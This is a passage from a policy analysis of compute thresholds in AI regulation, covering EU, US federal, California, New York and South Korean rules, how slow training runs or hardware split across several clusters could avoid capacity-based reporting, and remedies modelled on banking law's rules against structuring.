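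Companies developing models above the threshold had to tell the government about current and planned training, who owned and held the model's parameters, how the parameters were protected, and the results of safety tests. The duty began when a company demonstrated "an intent to develop" such a model, but the threshold referred to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which suggests that training had already finished. The order also didn't list what to count, so it was unclear whether fine-tuning or synthetic data belonged in the total.

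California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is more precise. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It doesn't list synthetic data generation, so a model trained largely on machine-written text could have a higher total under the EU's rules than under California's.

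All frontier developers in California must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue condition spares small firms this extra requirement even as cheaper chips let more of them afford to train models above a fixed compute threshold. But a well-funded startup with little revenue could also train a model of any size and have only the reporting duties.

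The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same compute threshold and the same $500 million revenue condition for the main duties. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

| Rule | Total, in operations | Revenue condition | Period of effect |
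|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | none | from 2 August 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | none | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million for the fuller duties | from 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | $500 million for the main duties | from 1 January 2027 |

No new federal total appears to have replaced the one in the order.

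South Korea has adopted the same method. Its AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, imposes safety duties on systems whose cumulative training computation reaches 10^26, a level the government set by decree. Heim and Koessler found an early draft of a Chinese AI law that would have made training computation one of several criteria for "critical AI".

### Who reports, and at what moment

Under Executive Order 14110, owners reported clusters and developers reported models. Oracle, as owner of the Abilene site, would have reported the cluster when it acquired the hardware. Its tenant OpenAI would have reported each model above the threshold, perhaps several a year from the same machines. If OpenAI pre-trained a model at Abilene and continued with reinforcement learning elsewhere, the model's total would cover both sites, while each owner's report would describe only its own hardware. An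 owner usually couldn't calculate the total even if the law required it, because a company that rents out chips knows how many hours a customer used but not how many models the customer trained in that time.

Developers can calculate most of the cumulative total before pre-training, so the Commission wants providers to estimate it before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the two-week notification period starts then. If the estimate falls short, the provider must keep tracking the total.

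The early estimate matters because training has become fast compared with the deadline. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second performs 10^25 operations in about three days. Colossus 2 would need under five hours if one job could use the whole site. If a regulator heard about a model two weeks after it crossed the threshold, training would often have already finished.

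Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to predict. A developer can continue it for as long as the model keeps improving, and may not decide when to stop until it sees the results. Had Beam crossed 10^25, it would have done so several weeks after pre-training ended, and the timing would have depended on the utilisation of the chips generating text. A careful provider could still have notified in advance, because the Commission expects notice once the crossing is "reasonably likely". However, the provider would have had to make a judgement about its research plans rather than multiply parameters by tokens.

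Some of the total may come from training after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of a single lifecycle, and requires the provider to monitor the total throughout. If a provider releases a model at 9 × 10^24 operations and later uses 2 × 10^24 on an update, then on the Commission's reading the model crosses the threshold with the update, and the duties for systemic risk start at that point. However, Recital 111 refers only to activities "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that the update doesn't count. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission has the better practical case, because the other reading would let a developer release a model early and do the rest of the training afterwards without triggering the presumption.

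### How many models are above the thresholds

Probably several dozen models have been trained with more than 10^25 operations, but nobody outside the companies can give an exact number. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports, secondhand, an Epoch AI count of over 30 in May 2026 and describes it as more than double an earlier figure. This is weak evidence of a sudden rise, because Epoch had already counted more than 30 by June 2025. The May figure is best read as an outdated minimum, and the true number is very likely higher after another year of larger training runs.

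There is less public evidence for the 10^26 threshold. Epoch has estimated that training xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 each took several times that amount of computation, and in 2025 it projected that about ten models would exceed the threshold by 2026.

Lists of models above the threshold can wrongly include models as well as omit them. Most leading developers no longer publish parameters, training data or chip-hours, so outsiders have to infer them from a model's speed, its price or the size of the company's data centres. Beam's utilisation averaged about 14% over its 21.9 days of pre-training, including failures and restarts. An outsider who assumed the customary 40% throughout would have estimated about 1.05 × 10^25 operations and wrongly added Beam to the list. Estimates that cover only pre-training leave out reinforcement learning and will miss models that crossed the threshold after pre-training.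 Counts also depend on what is treated as one model. If a provider sells five versions from one pre-training run under different names, the Commission would treat them as a single model, but a database may list them separately. Models that a company uses only internally may not appear on any list.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list would be more authoritative than any outside estimate, but it wouldn't be a count of models above 10^25. It would omit models whose providers successfully contested the presumption or never offered them in Europe, and it would include any that the Commission designated below that threshold.

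### Pressure to change the European figure

As more models cross the 10^25 threshold, governments have asked the Commission to raise it. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to press reports of an internal note cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, though "tens of models" were likely to pass the threshold within months. The amendments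 to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not change the threshold.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch models above a fixed level of danger, it should probably fall over time, since better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler accept that argument but also give reasons for raising the threshold, such as evidence that the models it catches are fairly harmless, or a growing number of small firms within its scope. The AI Act's own test is whether a model matches "the most advanced models", which the Commission has said isn't a fixed level of capability. Under that test, the case for a higher threshold is strong, because a model trained with 10^25 operations was near the frontier in 2023 and no longer is. But raising the threshold would mean that the EU no longer automatically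 examined models more capable than the ones that first worried its legislators. The Commission would have to identify those models itself before it could designate them individually.

The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law. Under Article 51, it must amend the threshold when technological progress makes that necessary, using a delegated act, a type of regulation the Commission adopts alone. The European Parliament and the member states then normally have three months to object.

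## Running slowly on a cluster below the capacity limit

A cluster below a capacity threshold can perform any number of operations if it runs for long enough. A slow run, meaning a training run that reaches a large total in this way, is the simplest objection to capacity thresholds. In premises, the objection goes as follows:

1. What a model can do depends on the total number of operations in its training, not on how fast the cluster performed them.
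2. The total is C = R × u × T, or peak capacity times utilisation times running time.
3. A capacity threshold limits R and leaves T free.
4. So a capacity threshold limits no total, and puts no ceiling on what a model can do.

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem. The same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs. Shavit (2023) writes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that for a bomb they are "just run for longer and in a different configuration". Knowing how many centrifuges or chips someone has doesn't reveal what they are using them for.

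Premise 2 is arithmetic. Premise 3 follows from the legal texts, since neither the 2023 order nor the Commerce Department's draft mentions running time in its definition of a cluster. Premise 1 is more open to question. It is also unclear how freely developers can choose T in practice, because they have good reasons not to let a run go on for years.

### How long a run takes at each capacity

At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster with half the capacity takes twice as long. The last column of the table assumes 14% utilisation instead, which is roughly Beam's average over calendar time.

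| Peak capacity, operations per second | H100s at 16 bits | Time to 10^25 at 40% | Time to 10^26 at 40% | Time to 10^26 at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 101,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 83 days |
| 5 × 10^19 | 50,600 | 5.8 days | 58 days | 165 days |
| 10^19 | 10,100 | 29 days | 289 days | 2.3 years |
| 10^18 | 1,010 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 23 years |

The cluster at half the threshold is the hardest to write rules for, because large pre-training runs often last about two months, and its owner could pass 10^26 in that time without deliberately running slowly. The cluster at a tenth of the threshold would have to run for much longer. The one at a hundredth can't realistically reach 10^26, but it can pass the European threshold of 10^25 in under ten months.

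At a given utilisation, every cluster in the table needs about 8,000 chip-years to reach 10^26 (one chip-year is one H100 running for a year). A developer who rents chips by the hour therefore pays about the same for a slow run as for a fast one, but one who buys them needs far less money at the start for a slow run. At recent construction costs, a cluster at a tenth of the threshold would cost about $300 million, compared with $3 billion for one at the threshold.

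### What a slow run escaped under the 2023 order

Under Executive Order 14110, a cluster at half the threshold fell outside the cluster clause, so its owner did not have to report it. But a company training a model on that cluster for 58 days still had to report the model, because the order's model clause counted total operations and the run would pass 10^26. The government would have learned about the model, but perhaps not the cluster's location or size.

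A slow run therefore avoids a capacity threshold that stands alone, but the order also had a threshold for total training compute. The provision on foreign cloud customers was an exception. It applied only when both the cluster and the model were large, so it missed slow runs altogether. For models trained mainly on biological data, the order set a lower total of 10^23 operations. About 100 H100s, with a thousandth of the threshold capacity, reach that total in 29 days, so the cluster clause was practically irrelevant for these models.

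A slow run to just over 10^25 on 1,010 H100s was below both of the order's main thresholds but above the European one.

### Whether speed matters

Premise 1 is almost exactly true of the model itself. Training adjusts the model's parameters in a sequence of steps, and a cluster with a tenth of the chips can work through the same steps in about ten times the time and end up with practically the same parameters.

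A cluster needs enough memory to hold the model during training. This rules out very small clusters, but none of those in the table. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1,010 of them have about 80,000. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the size of the leading open models (those whose parameters anyone can download) as around 1,000 gigabytes. Training needs several times as much memory as storing the parameters, but still much less than 80,000 gigabytes.

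Running slowly is a serious disadvantage in a race because the developer has to choose its training methods earlier. Suppose two developers each use 10^26 operations and finish on the same day, one after 29 days and the other after 289. The slower one had to choose its methods about 260 days earlier. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, the faster developer's operations are worth about 2.2 times as much. Barnett collects estimates of this improvement ranging from 3 to 60 times a year, and at 60 the faster developer's advantage would be about 18-fold. These figures probably overstate the slower developer's disadvantage, because it can adopt some improvements during a run.

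If both developers start on the same day instead, the slower one finishes eight and a half months later. That delay is longer than two estimates of the gaps between leading developers, so a company with a lead of that size would lose it by running slowly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities.

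This is a good reason to expect that leading companies won't choose slow runs merely to avoid a reporting duty. It applies much less to a government programme, or to anyone who wants a model of a particular ability and doesn't mind getting it late. Competition between developers should therefore give some reassurance to a regulator who is worried about the most advanced models, but not to one who is worried about a fixed level of danger, since a dangerous model is still dangerous if it is finished months later.

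Speed also matters after training, when it limits the number of copies a cluster can run. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations to produce a token. If the chips run at 10% of their rated speed and each copy produces 50 tokens per second, a cluster rated at 10^18 operations per second can run about 10,000 copies, and one rated at 10^20 can run about a million. Some proposals use a capacity limit to restrict this. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for example, proposes a limit of 10^27 operations on training and a separate limit of 10^20 operations per second on running a model.

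The limit is weaker than it looks because a developer can train a model slowly on one cluster and later run it on many others. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few, and separate copies don't need a fast network between them. The amount of work a cluster's models can do is also rising. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. By that measure, each unit of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

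### When waiting beats starting

The main economic reason against very long runs is that chips and training methods improve during the run, so someone who starts later with better ones can overtake it. This limits the run length T regardless of any law, and a short derivation gives the size of the limit.

Suppose the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, so that after S years it is e^(gS) times today's amount. A developer with a fixed budget needs a finished model by date E and buys chips at date S. The run lasts E − S years, and the computation it yields is proportional to

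(E − S) × e^(gS)

Starting later shortens the run but makes each dollar buy more. The derivative with respect to S is e^(gS) × [g(E − S) − 1]. This is positive as long as the run would last longer than 1/g, so the developer gains by waiting. It is negative when the run would be shorter than 1/g, so the developer has already waited too long. The yield is therefore greatest when

E − S = 1/g

If growth is 3 times a year, g = ln 3, or about 1.1, and the run lasts 11 months. If growth is 1.4 times a year, g is about 0.34 and the run lasts three years.

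The maximum is fairly flat. In this model, a run of length 2/g still yields 74% of the best possible amount, and a run of length 3/g yields 41%. Runs become increasingly wasteful beyond 1/g, but a developer with a reason to stay below a legal limit might accept some waste.

The derivation assumes a deadline, which a developer may not have. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and three colleagues at the University of Arizona's observatory, covers the case without one. It shows how to finish a fixed amount of work soonest when computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months. A job should start immediately if it would take less than 26 months on today's machines, which is 1/g at that rate of growth. For a job that would take 41 months, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a faster computer and finish 26 months later, about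 three months sooner than by starting at once. This version suits a legal threshold better, because 10^26 operations is a fixed amount of work.

### Estimates of the longest worthwhile run

In *The longest training run*, a report for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied the 1/g argument to AI. Counting only the improvement of chips, then a factor of about 1.3 a year, they found a limit of 3.6 years on the length of a run. Adding better methods, a factor of about 1.7 a year, reduced the limit to 1.2 years. Adding the growth of budgets reduced it to 6.5 months, because a developer who waits can also spend more.

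The effect of budgets depends on whether a developer can add new chips during a run, because a developer who can does not need to wait for the larger budget. In an analysis added in May 2026, Epoch put the limit at 10.2 months when chips, methods and budgets all improve and the developer can add chips during the run. Sevilla and colleagues took their figure for methods from research on image recognition and suspected it was too low for language models.

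Later estimates support these figures. In an update of the calculation, Epoch AI estimated that methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.35, for a combined factor of about 4. The longest worthwhile run is then 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three separate estimates for methods, in which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Without counting improvements in chips, those rates give limits of about 9 to 11.5 months.

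A developer who stays just below a capacity threshold has less reason to wait for better chips. They would make the permitted cluster cheaper but not faster, because the law would still limit it to the same number of operations per second. Only improvements in methods would still favour a later start. If methods improve threefold each year, the longest worthwhile run rises from 8.6 to about 11 months, long enough for a cluster with a capacity of 10^19 operations per second to pass 10^26 operations.

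| Growth per year | Longest worthwhile run (1/g) | Total on a 10^19 cluster in that time, at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 times (highest estimate for methods) | 2.9 months | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 4 times (methods and chips together) | 8.6 months | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 3 times (methods only) | 11 months | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 1.4 times | 3.0 years | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| 1.1 times | 10.5 years | 1.3 × 10^27 |

### How long real runs last

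Developers don't seem to make this calculation. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 student project mentored by Epoch researchers, tested the 2022 model on 95 training runs of known length. Developers optimising as the model assumes would use recent chips, but the average run used a type of chip that was two and a half years old, and got about half as much computation per second per dollar as the best chips would have given. Longer runs were also much better value for money, which suggests that most developers could have gained by running for longer.

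The longest run in the data, from 2019, lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. It exceeded the tightest limit, which was 5.4 months at the time, but not the others. The project therefore rejected the model as a description of how developers behave but accepted most of its limits as plausible. This is a fair reading, although the 95 runs may not be representative of the original 746, since most of the others had no recorded length.

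In a comment on the project, a member of Epoch's staff defended the limit of about a year but agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing the model late. The staff member also said that recent large runs had taken up to 90 days, citing Llama 3 as an example.

Training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, according to Epoch AI's update, which covers 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time. If this continues, run length will reach the 8.6-month limit in about May 2027, though the 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes runs of two to nine months in its forecasts.

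The trend toward longer training runs weakens capacity thresholds even if nobody tries to avoid them, because developers can reach a given total with a smaller cluster. A 90-day run reaches 10^26 operations on about 32,500 H100s, a third of the order's threshold, and a nine-month run does so on about 10,700. The largest developers are using larger clusters as well as longer runs, so their clusters are unlikely to fall below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Developers some distance behind the frontier are the most likely to have clusters below the limit.

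Hardware failures also limit long runs, but a slow run has about as many as a fast one, because chips fail roughly in proportion to chip-years and both runs use about the same number. One failed chip can stop the whole job, so failures do more damage on a large cluster. Beam's pre-training needed one recovery for about every 1,300 chip-days. At that rate, a cluster of 101,000 chips would stop about every 19 minutes, before it had regained full speed from the previous stop. Operators of very large clusters must do far better than this to train anything. A cluster of 1,010 chips would run for 31 hours between stops. Sevilla and colleagues cite a similar case, in which Meta could train continuously for only a day or two on 128 machines. Stopping every day or two is a nuisance, but it doesn't prevent a run from continuing for a year.

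Longer runs give a regulator more time to detect them. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* notes that inspectors who visit data centres periodically could miss a fast run. With one visit every three months, a 29-day run has about a one in three chance of being visited, whereas a 289-day run would span at least three visits. However, this helps only if inspectors visit clusters below the capacity threshold, which a register based on that threshold wouldn't list.

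### The effect of a freeze on chips and research

Governments that wanted to stop AI progress would probably have to restrict research as well as training. Barnett argues that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some research restrictions, because better methods would otherwise let developers build dangerous models below the training threshold. Agreements of this kind would also track new chips and direct them to monitored data centres.

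If such restrictions work, they lower g, removing the main reason to avoid very long runs. If methods improve threefold each year, a developer below the capacity limit should run for at most 11 months. If they improve 1.4-fold, the maximum worthwhile run is three years, and at 1.1-fold it is more than ten. Chip progress might also slow without any agreement. *Simulations* (2012), which applies the same waiting argument to computer models in physics, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

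Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, on the ground that a prohibited run on them would be "infeasibly slow". With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. Two years is a long time when methods improve threefold each year, but it is the best run length when they improve by 1.65 times a year. The agreement's research ban is meant to slow progress well below its present rate, so if the ban succeeded, a two-year run would be more attractive. The proposal partly allows for this, because the agreement's technical body could lower the limit, for example to 8 H100-equivalents.

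A research freeze still helps the regulator on balance. Without one, if methods go on improving threefold each year, after three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using only 3.7 × 10^24. A cluster of 1,010 H100s performs that many in 107 days. With research frozen, the same cluster would perform only 3.8 × 10^25 operations in three years, and the resulting model would still fall well short of the 10^26 model. The freeze makes a slow run a better choice than waiting, but it greatly reduces what a small cluster can achieve. It also means that the regulator doesn't have to keep lowering the capacity limit.

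Chip failures would become a constraint under a freeze, since replacements would be hard to obtain. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. If chips fail at a constant rate with that average, and nobody can replace them, a cluster can do only as much computation over its whole life as it would in 2.8 years with every chip working. Reaching 10^26 at 40% utilisation would then take at least 2,900 H100s, however long they ran. This figure is rough, because Titan ran from 2012 to 2019, many of its replacement chips lasted longer than the originals, and an H100 under constant load may last a longer or shorter time.

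### Deriving a capacity limit from a total

The identity C = R × u × T can be turned round to show how low a capacity limit would have to be to catch slow runs. The regulator chooses the total it cares about and the longest run it considers realistic, and calculates

R = C / (u × T)

For a total of 10^26 operations, 40% utilisation and a one-year run, R is about 8 × 10^18 operations per second. That is the capacity of about 8,000 H100s, or 8% of the order's figure. If the limit were set at R, a cluster above it would have to be reported, and one below it could not reach 10^26 operations within a year at that utilisation.

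| Longest run to catch | Capacity limit for 10^26 | H100s | H100s for 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9.6 × 10^19 | 97,500 | 9,750 |
| 90 days | 3.2 × 10^19 | 32,500 | 3,250 |
| 180 days | 1.6 × 10^19 | 16,300 | 1,630 |
| 1 year | 7.9 × 10^18 | 8,000 | 800 |
| 3 years | 2.6 × 10^18 | 2,670 | 267 |

By this calculation, the order's limit of 10^20 was suited to catching runs of about a month. A year is a reasonable run length to plan for while methods improve about threefold a year, since it is slightly longer than the longest worthwhile run and twice as long as the longest run in the 2023 data. If progress slowed to a factor of 1.4 a year, the regulator would need to use the three-year row.

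The limit should assume the highest utilisation a developer could plausibly achieve. Assuming Beam's 14% would allow a cluster almost three times as large, and a more efficient developer could then pass 10^26 operations in about four months. Assuming 50% would lower the one-year limit from 8,000 H100s to 6,400. Precision has a larger effect, since 8-bit training would lower the limit from 8,000 H100s to about 4,000. The law could keep the figure of 8 × 10^18 operations per second if it specified 8-bit precision, because 4,000 H100s reach that speed at 8 bits.

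The lower limit would cover many more owners. A cluster of 8,000 H100-equivalents costs about $240 million at recent construction prices, and would draw about 7 megawatts if it used as much power per H100-equivalent as Meta's site at Aiken. Meta's two clusters of 24,576 H100s, which fell just short of the order's threshold, would be well above this limit at 16 bits. So would the cluster on which Reflection pre-trained Beam, which has a peak of 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, although that run took only about a thirtieth of 10^26 operations. Nobody appears to have published a count of owners at the lower limit, and clusters of this size are generally too small for Epoch's database.

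Whether those extra reports are worthwhile depends on what else the law requires. If developers must already report any model above 10^26, a low capacity limit mainly helps find those who don't. Without such a duty, the low limit is the only protection against slow runs, and it has to be low enough to cover the longest run anyone might attempt. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends limiting cluster size only in combination with mechanisms that track or limit total computation over time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them specify thresholds, and three of those limit both total computation and cluster capacity.

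## Dividing the hardware among several clusters, sites or owners

A developer can train a model quickly and still avoid a capacity threshold by spreading the run over several clusters that are each below the limit. Suppose a developer uses 120,000 H100s. Together they perform 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, which is over the threshold in Executive Order 14110, and at 40% utilisation they reach 10^26 operations in 24 days. If the same chips form three clusters of 40,000, each has 40% of the threshold capacity. Training on just one of those clusters would take 73 days.

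In C = R × u × T, a slow run keeps the computing capacity R low and lengthens the training time T. Dividing the hardware keeps the combined R high and T short, so most of the arguments against slow runs don't apply. The developer doesn't have to commit to its methods months earlier or finish after its competitors. The main technical drawback is lower utilization u, because the clusters have to exchange data and some chips sit idle while they do.

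Dividing the hardware does not change the total number of operations used in training. As with a slow run, the developer would still have had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations under both the order and the Commerce Department's draft in the Federal Register (2024), but the government would have had no cluster report to compare with the developer's model report.

### What each rule counts as one cluster

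Under the order's definition, a cluster must be in one data centre, have a fast network and have enough capacity. The 2024 proposal dropped the single-data-centre requirement. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The table shows what would count as one cluster under each text in four cases.

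| Case | Order of October 2023 | Proposal of September 2024 | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buildings on one campus, with a link above 300 gigabits per second | Unclear | One cluster | One cluster |
| Two distant campuses with the same kind of link | Two clusters | Probably one | One cluster |
| One developer renting from three cloud companies, with slower links between them | Three clusters | Three clusters | One if the chips work together on the job |
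| One owner with twelve unconnected clusters in different places | Twelve clusters | Twelve clusters | Twelve clusters |

It is unclear whether the two buildings count as one cluster, because the order doesn't define "datacenter". The distant campuses probably count as one, but a long-distance link may not be "data center networking".

Renting from three companies also makes it unclear who would have to report. Even if fast links joined the three sets of chips into one cluster under the proposal, each cloud company would own only a third of it. The proposal applies the duty to each person or organisation separately and has no clause that adds their holdings together. The developer might count as "coming into possession" of the whole cluster, but as a tenant it could dispute that. The owner of twelve clusters has a simpler defence, because the order required owners to report the computing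 power "available in each cluster", not their total (Executive Office of the President).

Removing the location condition can also make the definition too broad. A large cloud company may connect all its data centres with links faster than 300 gigabits per second to move customers' files and back up data. Ten sites with 20,000 H100s each would then count as a single cluster at twice the threshold, even if the company never trained a model across more than one site.

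Scher and colleagues' third alternative avoids this problem for chips in different places, because it depends on whether the chips actually work together. But an inspector can't determine that by counting chips and cables. The inspector would need to know what the owner or customer is running, which a regulator can otherwise ignore under a capacity threshold.

### Why the definitions mention the network

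The network condition rests on the assumption that training a large model needs very fast links. Developers commonly train several copies of a model at once, each on a different part of the data. After each step, they must combine the adjustments from all the copies, or the copies would become different models.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, one set of adjustments to the parameters, at 16 bits each, is 810 gigabytes. Sending it once takes about 65 seconds over a single link of 100 gigabits per second, and about 22 seconds over a link of 300. A training step may take only a few seconds, so chips that depended on one such link would sit idle most of the time. Real clusters use many links in parallel. If training requires a fast network, a regulator can safely count chips without one between them as separate clusters.

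Low-communication training weakens the assumption because it reduces the amount of data that groups of chips must exchange, often by a factor of as much as 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025).

### Training across distant sites

Leading developers already train models across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though neither company has published the distances between the sites. Developers usually do this because enough electricity is hard to obtain in one place. By mid-2025 the largest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 reached 5 gigawatts or more. These companies would gain little from the gap in the order's definition, since each of their largest sites has several times the threshold capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The gap matters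 more for developers whose combined capacity is only a few times the threshold.

Openly documented training runs over ordinary internet connections have been much smaller. Kryś and colleagues report that start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research had pre-trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on about a trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold and less than a thousandth of the American one. The models also did worse on tests than others of similar size, although their developers had mostly wanted to show that such training was possible. These examples date from 2024 and early 2025, so the largest runs of this kind are probably bigger now.

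The companies and the start-ups differ in scale, but for a legislator it also matters whether a training run has a central coordinator. Kryś and colleagues propose calling training "distributed" if it runs across several sites under one coordinator, and "decentralised" if it runs on chips contributed by a community, without a central coordinator. A law can make the coordinator of a distributed run responsible for all the hardware, but in a fully decentralised run each participant would own a few chips and nobody would possess or rent the whole. No project had reached that stage by mid-2025, but several start-ups were aiming for it, and the most prominent had raised about $145 million between them.

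Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins fold, gives a rough idea of how much hardware a community could contribute. At its peak it had about 280,000 graphics chips and passed 10^18 operations per second, a hundredth of the order's threshold. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying that figure directly to AI, because training puts very different demands on the chips. A decentralised run would be much more likely to exceed a low threshold, like Scher and colleagues' 16 H100-equivalents, than one as high as the order's.

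### Compute structuring and its model in banking law

Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for avoiding government oversight by dividing a training run into smaller workloads that run in parallel at different cloud providers. The term comes from American banking law, as bank customers have long had the same incentive to divide cash deposits.

Under rules based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank must report to the Treasury any cash transaction above $10,000. On its own, this requirement would let a customer with $18,000 deposit $9,000 twice without a report. The regulations therefore require the bank to treat several cash transactions, at any of its domestic branches, as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. This still does not cover a customer who uses two banks or comes back the next day. Courts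 disagreed about whether such customers had broken any law, and in 1986 Congress made structuring, which means dividing transactions to evade the report, a separate offence. It is a crime even if the money is legal.

The American rules on clusters included only a reporting threshold, like the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions. Neither the 2023 order nor the 2024 proposal required anyone to add clusters together or prohibited dividing one.

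Banking law is a good guide to the kinds of rules a legislator would need, but a weaker guide to how well they would work. One difficulty is that two clusters of 60,000 H100s are equivalent to one of 120,000 only while they work on the same job, whereas two deposits of $9,000 make $18,000 whatever the customer does next. A regulator who adds clusters together must either find out what they are doing or accept that many of the totals won't correspond to any real training capacity. Banks also add up cash over a single day, but a large training run lasts weeks or months, so a cloud provider would have to keep a running total for each customer.

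Intent is also harder to judge than in banking. Few people have an innocent reason to split a single cash deposit, but developers may rent from several companies because prices differ, no single company has enough free chips, or they want a backup in case one fails. Even in banking, enforcement has hurt people whose money was legal. The Internal Revenue Service seized the accounts of small businesses that had made frequent deposits below $10,000, and in 2014 it announced that it would generally stop doing so where the cash came from a legal source.

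The largest difference is that banks all report to one agency, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which can match records of the same customer from different banks, while cloud providers have no such agency. Banks must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, so the agency learns about some customers who stay under the main limit. Each cloud provider knows what a customer rents from it, but not what the customer rents elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that providers' billing records already contain much of the information needed for monitoring, but that each provider's records cover only that provider and leave out hardware that developers own. Software that distinguishes AI training from other work has been 95% accurate in cooperative tests, but it is less accurate when a run is spread over several providers.

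Computing is easier to oversee than banking in one respect. The United States has thousands of banks, but far fewer companies can rent out tens of thousands of AI chips. If a law required those companies to report to one agency, the agency would have much less data to match.

### Adding hardware together by owner or by customer

The simplest remedy is to count all of an owner's hardware, wherever it is. The owner of twelve clusters of 10,000 H100s would then report 120,000 H100s, and nobody would have to decide whether two buildings are one data centre. The rule would also need to count hardware held by affiliated companies, because an owner could otherwise put each cluster in a separate subsidiary. There is a precedent for this in California's SB 53, which counts affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold.

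Counting by owner is easy to administer because chip purchases leave invoices and most large owners are well known, but the resulting figure is less informative about how the chips are used. A cloud company that rents 120,000 chips to thousands of unrelated customers would report the same capacity as a developer that uses 120,000 chips for one model. Counting by owner also misses a developer that owns no chips and rents them from three companies.

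Counting by customer covers that developer and comes closest to what a capacity threshold is meant to measure, but it works only if someone can combine the providers' records. Providers would resist sharing customer lists with each other, partly because they are competitors and because some also develop models and would learn how much computing power their rivals were using. Reporting separately to a government agency would avoid this problem, as it does in banking.

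Such reports would have to start well below the limit. Suppose every provider reports any customer who rents at least a fraction f of the threshold capacity. An unreported customer could then reach the threshold only by using more than 1/f providers. Under a threshold of 10^20, if f is a fifth, reports start at about 20,000 H100s and an unreported customer would need at least six providers. If f is a twentieth, reports start at about 5,000 H100s and the customer would need at least 21. The lower figure would catch more divided runs, but also many more customers who aren't trying to evade the threshold.

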